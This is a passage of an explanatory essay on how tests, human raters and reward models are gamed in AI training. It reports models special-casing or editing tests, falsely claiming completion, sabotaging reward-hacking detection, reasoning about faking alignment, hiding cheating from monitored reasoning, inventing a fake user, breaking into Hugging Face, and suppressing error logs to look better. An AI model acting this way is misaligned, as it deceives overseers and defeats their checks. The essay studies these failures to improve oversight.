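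These benchmarks measure finished models, and the tasks companies use for training are mostly private. But both use the same kind of test, and a faulty test does more harm in training. If a test requires a class name that the task never states, eight honest and competent attempts may all fail, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from them. If one of the eight passes because the policy reproduced the original fix from memory or found a way to edit the test, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces the illegitimate method.

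Tests can also pass work that the policy did not do. Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, built an agent to read the records of models working on SWE-bench Pro. According to Hyrax's (2026) account of the results, 63% of the successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the public web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, and perhaps looked it up because that was easier.

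Code can pass its tests and still not be good enough for the project. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the human-written tests on 38% of the tasks, but the researchers judged none of it ready to add to the project as it stood. Common faults were poor test coverage, formatting and code quality. The researchers estimated that even code that passed every test needed another 20 to 30 minutes of repair, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

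Eighteen tasks is a small sample, and coding models have improved greatly since early 2025. A developer can also add an automatic check for formatting or missing tests. But much of the new program's value to the bank depends on whether engineers will be able to maintain the code in five years, which is harder to test.

### When honest work cannot pass

Researchers can measure cheating cleanly by setting a task that can't be completed honestly. Suppose they add a test to the leap-year suite that expects 2023 to be a leap year, while the instructions still ask for the correct calendar rule. No program can satisfy both, so any program that passes has special-cased the test or tampered with it. A good engineer would report the contradiction, but the test suite gives that report 0 and the special-cased program 1.

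Of the two rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite for such tasks, 45% is how often Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat, and 29% is how often GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. A model can try to cheat and admit it, or falsely claim to have finished without tampering with the tests. The rates also come from two companies' own tests, so they can't be used to compare the models' honesty. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks, though many of the errors are still relatively easy to catch.

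Developers put impossible tasks in tests of honesty on purpose, but the SWE-bench audits suggest that ordinary task collections also contain many by accident. A developer could reward the policy for reporting that a task is impossible, but would need to know which ones actually are. Otherwise the policy could collect the reward by calling every difficult task impossible.

### What else a policy learns from cheating

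A policy that special-cases tests is a nuisance to programmers, but a more serious worry is that rewarding cheating may also change how the policy behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They took a model trained only to predict text and gave it extra documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew were vulnerable to these cheats.

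The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores on tests of broader misbehaviour rose sharply, although training had not rewarded that misbehaviour. When they asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted as an agent.

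The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method the researchers call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions learns to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission breaks this association. The method limits the side effects of a bad check but does not improve the code.

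Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, which they named Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests that involved no hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do such things.

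The two results may be more similar than they look. In both, the model behaved well in conversation but badly in another kind of setting, after human-feedback training in the 2025 study and without any special remedy in Hacker Opus. But the settings differed, and Hacker Opus behaved badly only in situations that looked like graded tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers can build such situations and observe the model in them. It is less reassuring if the model's ordinary work comes to resemble a graded task, as it might when a company tracks an agent's performance by numbers.

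### What happens when developers penalise cheating

Looking for cheating and subtracting points for it may not stop it. Paul Christiano, who had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, cast doubt on this approach in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He argued that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years, partly because current training produces systems that pursue high scores. In his introduction to the published lectures, Rob Wiblin summarises one of the main claims as being that models which developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

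A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a passing program earns 1 point, a program that a detector identifies as a cheat loses c points, and the detector catches a particular kind of cheat with probability d. The average score for that cheat is

(1 − d) − c·d,

which is positive whenever d is less than 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, training still rewards any cheat that the detector catches less than half the time. If deleting the test file gets caught 95% of the time, it scores −0.9 on average and dies out. Hiding a list of expected answers deep inside the code might get caught 20% of the time, and it scores +0.6. An honest attempt that succeeds 90% of the time beats both, so on tasks the policy can do, the penalty works as intended. On an impossible task the honest attempt scores 0 and the hidden list wins.

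Heavier penalties help up to a point. With c = 99, only cheats that the detector catches less than 1% of the time remain worthwhile. But if the detector sometimes accuses honest programs, a penalty that heavy would also greatly reduce the expected reward for honest work, and no penalty affects a cheat that the detector never catches.

The best evidence for Christiano's claim comes from an OpenAI study of its model o3-mini, though the study only partly supports it. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* reports that the researchers penalised the model when its written reasoning expressed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. This is a strong reason not to use a model's reasoning both to catch cheating and to train the model, since training can destroy the evidence. The study does not show what happens when a detector checks the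 code itself and catches most of the cheating.

Other reports describe models hiding what they have done, a related but different problem. In an interview with Persuasion, Nate Soares, an AI researcher who is pessimistic about current methods, passed on user reports of a model that apologised for changing the tests, then changed them again and hid that it had done so. This happened within a conversation, so no training penalty was involved. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an example Christiano gave from a test of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code to complete its task, hid the evidence from the project's maintainer, and used a second, invented user to vouch for the request.

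In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano said that the agents had started cheating and then recognised that they would be penalised if the evaluators found out. If that is right, the threat of a penalty gave the agents a reason to find out how they were being judged. But the incident can't establish the claim about cleverer cheating, which needs a controlled comparison of training with and without penalties.

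### Repairing a check

Developers have a good record of repairing checks once they know what is wrong. An engineer can add 1900 to the leap-year tests in a few seconds. Cursor blocked access to the project history, and OpenAI dropped two benchmarks after its auditors compared the tests with the task descriptions. This kind of experience makes some researchers hopeful about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. In the same article, Jan Leike makes a similar case for improving safeguards step by step along with the models.

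For code, this is largely persuasive, but tests that wrongly approve bad work take longer to fix than tests that wrongly reject good work. When a test rejects good work, the failure is surprising and people investigate it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, began with tasks that its models kept failing. When a test approves bad work, the score rises as people hoped, so they have less reason to investigate. Cursor found the retrieved fixes only by reviewing runs that had counted as successes. A developer who investigates only failures will gradually remove the errors that hold the policy back and leave the ones that it exploits.

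According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, though he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The difference is whether anyone can recognise the remaining errors. A leap-year function without the century exception would work at the bank until 29 February 2100, but anyone who knows the calendar can spot the mistake today. When auditors disagree with a SWE-bench test, they can settle the matter by reading the task description. The safety assessment has no such text, so disputes over it come down to people's judgement.

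## Ask people to judge the result

When no program can decide whether a result is good, a developer can ask people. RLHF works this way, and companies have used it to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People can score qualities that no test suite covers, such as whether an explanation is clear or whether engineers will be able to maintain the bank's new program. But the people judging get tired, prefer some answers for bad reasons, and often see only part of what a policy did.

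### How an opinion becomes a score

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually assume that raters pick the better answer more often when the difference in quality is larger. If g(A) and g(B) are the values of two answers, the standard formula is

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B))).

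Two equally good answers each win half the time. An answer that is one point better wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points better wins 95%. The developer uses the formula in reverse to infer the gap from raters' choices. If they pick A over B 73% of the time, A must be worth one point more. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in theory, enough choices reveal the gap between any two results, provided that raters follow the formula and see everything that matters.

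A comparison shows which answer is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If two versions of the bank's login code both leak passwords, the rater still picks one. An expert can instead grade each result on its own, either as right or wrong or with a mark out of five. That gives an absolute standard, although two experts may give the same result different marks.

Time is the other constraint. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) notes that judgments from several experts with no time limit come closest to true quality but cost too much for large-scale training. Developers therefore collect quicker ratings from individuals, and some of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on it. Most developers then train a reward model on the ratings.

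### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A rater who misreads a question or clicks the wrong button makes a random error. These errors help a bad answer in some comparisons and hurt it in others, so they cancel out over many ratings. The formula above allows for them by giving raters a 27% chance of choosing the worse of two answers that are one point apart. Random errors make training slower and more expensive, but they don't push the policy in any particular direction.

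Human raters make systematic errors. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research that found raters overlook subtle mistakes and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched what the user already believed. Training on such preferences sometimes made models agree with users rather than tell the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Flattery that extreme is easy to notice, but a slight preference for confident answers is hard to see in any single rating.

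Suppose raters unconsciously add two points for a confident tone. A careful, correct answer is worth 3 and a confident, wrong one is worth 2, but raters score the wrong one as a 4 and pick it 73% of the time. Collecting ten thousand more ratings would only make the estimate of that rate more precise, and the policy would still learn to sound confident.

Some of these habits used to be sensible. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. This did little harm when writing well took months of effort. But a language model can now write competent prose about anything, so reviewers can no longer use the prose to tell good work from bad. Kostakos proposes that they mostly ignore it. That would remove one source of error, but they would still have to judge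 the method directly, which is harder.

### The same rater on a harder task

A rater's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the task is harder, even if the rater's error rates stay the same. Suppose that a rater approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and that 10% of a policy's attempts are correct. Out of 1,000 attempts, the rater approves 95 of the 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 68% of the approved answers are correct. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are correct, the rater approves nine or ten correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 16% of the approved answers are correct.

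This rater's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, while odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. To get back to 68% on the harder task, the rater would have to approve only about 0.45% of wrong answers, 11 times fewer than before. But a harder task probably raises the rater's error rate.

These figures describe the policy before training, and the effect of training depends on which wrong answers the rater approves. If every wrong answer has the same 5% chance of approval, correct answers earn 0.95 on average and wrong ones earn 0.05, so training favours correct answers wherever the policy can find them. But suppose 5% of the wrong answers cite an invented, plausible source, and the rater approves all of these and rejects every other wrong answer. An answer with an invented source then earns 1, slightly more than a correct answer,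 and is much easier to produce. A developer who measured only the error rate before training could not tell these two raters apart.

### A test with time limits

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF unintentionally makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They describe their study as the first systematic one of this unintended effect. They used one reading task and one programming task, and took the correct answers from people who had worked without a time limit.

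In the reading task, a rater received a passage of several thousand words, a question with two possible answers, and a model's chosen answer with its argument for that choice. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters, hired online, were native English speakers, and many were teachers, writers or editors. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a result came from the model before or after RLHF.

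| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong results approved before RLHF | Wrong results approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

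Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. With the reward model trained on similar answers, the raters' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazy.

The raters' comments suggest how the models misled them. Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and it made up evidence, including statistics, that people found convincing. The programming model wrote tangled code that raters could not follow, so they relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs sometimes passed them all. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong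 results misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the score rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The programming experiment rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark, not for human ratings. This reward was based on a pilot study in which raters checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average. Errors in the resulting programs were to be expected, because policies can exploit weak test suites. The new finding was that people who wrote their own tests missed the errors too.

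Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. In one experiment, they found that the reward model never saw the story that the questions were about. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial and don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how far ordinary RLHF leads models to act on it.

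The criticism is serious because a reward model without access to the story cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can reward only arguments that sound right. The reading results are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, since ordinary raters can usually check something. They may be more relevant to tasks where the judge lacks the facts, but results produced by a bug are a poor substitute for an experiment designed to test this.

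A separate study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion. It compares a model before and after RLHF and counts four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After training, more than 80% of the answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. However, satisfied users may not have looked for errors, so this is weaker evidence about careful raters than a sound version of the reading experiment would be.

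### What the rater does not see

Even a rater with unlimited patience can misjudge the work if part of what happened is hidden. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's work for the bank may see the finished code and a summary, but not every command the agent ran. Researchers call this partial observability, and Lang and colleagues worked out what behaviour RLHF rewards in this situation.

Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs its average apparent value, given what the rater sees and believes. The policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater overrates its work, counting underrated work as zero. Its underestimation error is the average amount by which the rater underrates its work, counting overrated work as zero. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, such as the best one available.

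- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly by making the rater overrate it.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower J. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

Ordinary RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same to the rater. They prove that if a policy has the highest J_obs but not the highest J, it must show at least one of these behaviours relative to any policy that has the highest J but a lower J_obs.

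The main example is an AI assistant that installs two pieces of software. Installing the first earns 1 point. Installing the second as well adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can switch off error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 instead of 5. The rater sees only the log. If the second piece of software doesn't appear in the log, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped after the first or hid a failure.

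Suppose the second installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. An honest attempt is worth 11 or −4, which averages 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An attempt that hides errors is worth 11 or −5, which averages 3. But the rater values the silent log at −2, halfway between a harmless stop (1) and a hidden failure (−5). The attempt that hides errors therefore appears to average 4.5, and RLHF selects it.

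A more suspicious rater would prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer earns a higher reward once the rater thinks that more than 83% of silent logs result from hidden failures. But suspicion can cause the opposite problem when the second installation is unlikely to work, as the right-hand half of the table shows.

| What the assistant does after the first installation | True value (works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
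|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the second, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the second, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the assistant ought to stop, but stopping leaves a log with no output, which the rater distrusts. RLHF instead selects an openly logged attempt that will probably fail, because the log at least shows that the assistant has hidden nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the real value by 3.5 points.

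Lang and colleagues tried to correct for what the rater can't see by building the rater's beliefs into the training procedure. In tests with simulated raters, this found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of the three to luck. It failed in the remaining case, where the installation works half the time. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the rater's choices give the developer no basis for scoring the two differently. The method also requires the developer to know what each rater believes about things they did not see, and real people's beliefs vary.

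The examples are deliberately tiny, and their raters are more rational than real people. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to do at least as badly. The most direct remedy is to show the rater more, for instance by making it impossible to switch off the error messages. That works when the developer knows what a policy might hide, but raters can still miss a failure in a log of ten thousand lines.

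### Persuasive answers and long queues

A rater's errors matter more if the AI being trained is good at causing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems change people's minds, using 18,978 written conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

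Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching.

Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If raters of AI work were equally bad at this, a policy could raise its score by adding claims, true or false.

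That condition may well not hold. The participants were giving opinions on policy, where there is often no correct answer, and nobody was paying them to find mistakes. They also had little chance to look anything up during a 14-minute chat, whereas a programmer can check code by running it. The effects faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this is less reassuring for a developer than for a voter, because a rater gives the score straight away. The study suggests that a developer could help by limiting the length of the AI's explanations, but even at human length, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

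The volume of work to review causes trouble in software even when nobody is arguing a case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

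The company came close to its target after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and automated review covered more of them than human review did. More and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. If a developer had used those approvals as a reward, the reward would have become less and less informative.

However, engineers reversed or repaired merged changes about as often as before, so the code did not visibly get worse. Perhaps the AI's code was good enough to need less scrutiny, or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. But reversals and repairs reflect only the problems that somebody noticed. The data also come from a single company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools and whose developers chose when to adopt them.

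### How far time, expertise and tools help

Critics could reply that these studies used hurried or inexpert raters, and that a developer training an important system can hire better ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability, but their materials partly support this reply. People given three minutes got the reading questions wrong more than half the time, whereas three to five people working without a time limit had answered the same questions well enough to supply the answer key. Those people did not have a model arguing for the wrong answer, but they also had the whole story, and a reader with more time can check an argument against the text.

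Expertise helps in a similar way. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes asking Claude to select the most relevant papers on a question and write a three-page review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but only someone who knew the field could see its flaws, and correcting them required reading the papers. An expert rater with only three minutes could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what the review should have said.

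Even experts with time notice different things. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The points that two human reviewers raised about the same paper overlapped by only 3.4%. Each extra reviewer therefore adds something, but a single review may miss a lot. If two reviewers drew at random from one pool of valid points, an overlap that small would mean that each had found only a few percent of the pool. An expert probably finds a larger share of the serious flaws than that, because reviewers specialise and many of their points are matters of taste.

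Extra raters help most when their mistakes are independent. In the earlier task, 1% of attempts are correct, and raters approve 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If two independent raters must both approve, the share of approved answers that are correct rises from 16% to about 78%, and with three it reaches about 99%. But if one wrong answer in 200 fools every rater, about five wrong answers in every 1,000 attempts will always get through, alongside at most ten correct ones, so no number of raters can lift the share above about two-thirds. Training makes this worse, because the only wrong answers that still earn a reward are the ones that fool every rater.

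Tools can break that pattern if they reveal something that all the raters would have missed. Wen and colleagues' programmers could run code but still missed errors because they tested too little. A larger test suite would have caught many of those errors. Leike reports that written critiques from an AI model helped people find more flaws in summaries. For the safety assessment, more time and better tools would certainly improve the verdict, but there is no equivalent of the untimed answer key to measure by how much.

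## Train a model of the judgement and optimise against it

Reinforcement learning uses far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the policy's outputs. This saves a great deal of labour, but the reward model can mispredict how people would rate an output, in addition to any mistakes the raters themselves can make in judging the work.

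### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The developer adds an output that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a request x and an answer y. The formula that links raters' choices to differences in quality, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into P, the predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B. For each comparison in which the rater did pick A, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

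L = −log P = log(1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

If the network gives the chosen answer a 1 and the rejected answer a 0, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, P is 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the network gets a larger correction. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

The reward model needs many varied comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times brought no improvement.

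### Rubrics and model graders

For essays, advice and research, a developer can also have a language model score answers using written instructions. These often include a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for advice to someone who owes tax might give 3 points for stating the deadline and 2 for explaining how to pay in instalments, and subtract 4 for suggesting that the person ignore letters about the debt. The model decides which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the points.

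A rubric splits a fuzzy judgement into smaller questions, some of which are fairly crisp, and the developer can see why an answer scored as it did. But like a test suite, it covers only what its author thought of. An answer can earn the 2 points for instalments even if it gets the terms wrong. This problem is worse for research. A grader can easily tell whether a paper reports a control experiment, but deciding whether it was the right control takes the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

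Yang and colleagues describe using rubrics and model graders to apply the same criteria to many attempts, though the scores remain proxies for what the developer wants. The model being trained can also grade its own attempts. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who now works on alignment at a new organisation called Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he believes AI companies have trained on models' critiques of their own results since OpenAI's o1. This is an informed guess, as he has not worked at one of the companies during that period. He thinks the method extends training to fuzzier tasks, "but eventually it breaks down".

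Irving still expects models to become good at fuzzy tasks within a few years, because companies keep collecting better data, but he worries about reliability. A policy that holds a false belief about tax law will probably approve advice based on it. Yang and colleagues warn of a broader version of this problem, in which policies, the systems that set their tasks and the systems that grade them all adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or falls. They recommend evaluating the feedback separately from the policy. This is hard on open-ended tasks, because nobody has an independent standard. Researchers who want exact measurements therefore often treat one model as the truth and study how well other models imitate it.

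### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and defined true quality as the score it gave. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the large one.

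They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the researchers measured how far the result had moved from the starting policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. A policy that always gives an answer which previously had a 1% chance is log 100, or about 4.6, away from where it started. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

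With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and with the starting policy's quality set to zero, true quality followed these formulas closely:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The table shows the calculation for best-of-n with the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

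| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | −1.25 |

Choosing from six answers brings three-quarters of the possible gain in quality. Quality peaks at about 150 answers, and at 24 million the selected answer is no better than one picked at random. This is overoptimisation, in which quality falls while the reward model's own score keeps rising, as the score did in the Atari experiment.

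Nobody is likely to generate 24 million answers to one request, but reinforcement learning can move a policy a long way from its starting point. In the reinforcement learning formula, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4. The coefficients have different meanings in the two formulas, so these values can't be compared with those in the table. The reinforcement learning formula also fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

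The evidence for the curves is good. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

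### Why quality falls

Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score R is the true quality Q plus independent noise Z with an average of zero, and both are normally distributed, then the expected quality of an answer with score r is

average of Q + (r − average of Q) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(Z)).

When quality and error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better, so a higher score still means a better answer. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping.

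Larger reward models made fewer errors of this kind. As the reward model grew, the coefficient β fell smoothly under both methods, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of a lower β. If α stays at 1 and β falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the best achievable quality doubles to 2. The peak moves to d = 4, where the smaller reward model had no gain left, but quality still falls beyond that peak.

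A result from Gao and colleagues counts against the argument that stronger policies find more of the judge's errors. They had expected a policy with 6 billion parameters to overoptimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and true quality was almost the same. However, they tested only two sizes, and they did not think either policy could manipulate the reward model on purpose. They warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

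The experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes, because its labels were correct by definition. A reward model that predicted those labels perfectly would show no overoptimisation, but a perfect model of human raters would still reward flattery whenever they did.

### How much more data helps

A developer whose reward model is too easy to exploit can buy more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much this could help at best. They assume that the true quality of different answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move no further than a KL divergence of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

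σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the proportion of answers that are relevant to any given request. The reason is fairly simple. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which on average no more than 2pM are relevant to a new request. Even a perfect ranking would only let the developer pick the best of those, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The KL limit caps the gain in a similar way.

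This ceiling rises very slowly. If we take p = 1 for simplicity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. Doubling it would take about a trillion comparisons.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak quality closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to √M fitted far worse. The pattern held even with a third of the labels randomly reversed, which supports the view that random errors mainly increase the amount of data needed. The researchers have not yet tested the prediction with human raters or by training a policy. Even so, collecting more comparisons looks like a slow way to improve a reward model, and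 the calculation assumes that the comparisons contain no systematic errors.

### A theorem about imperfect proxies

Experiments can show that particular proxies fail, but they can't show whether a better one would. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect proxy could be safe to optimise whatever path training took. Let J_R(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy and J_Q(π) its average true quality. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

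J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_Q(π′) < J_Q(π).

In other words, a switch that improves the score can make the results worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true quality. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen seems safe, because if the robot cleans each room either fully or not at all, cleaning at least one more rewarded room always makes up for not cleaning the kitchen.

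The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else has a score of 1 and a true quality of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine days in ten, has a lower score, 0.9, but a true quality of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

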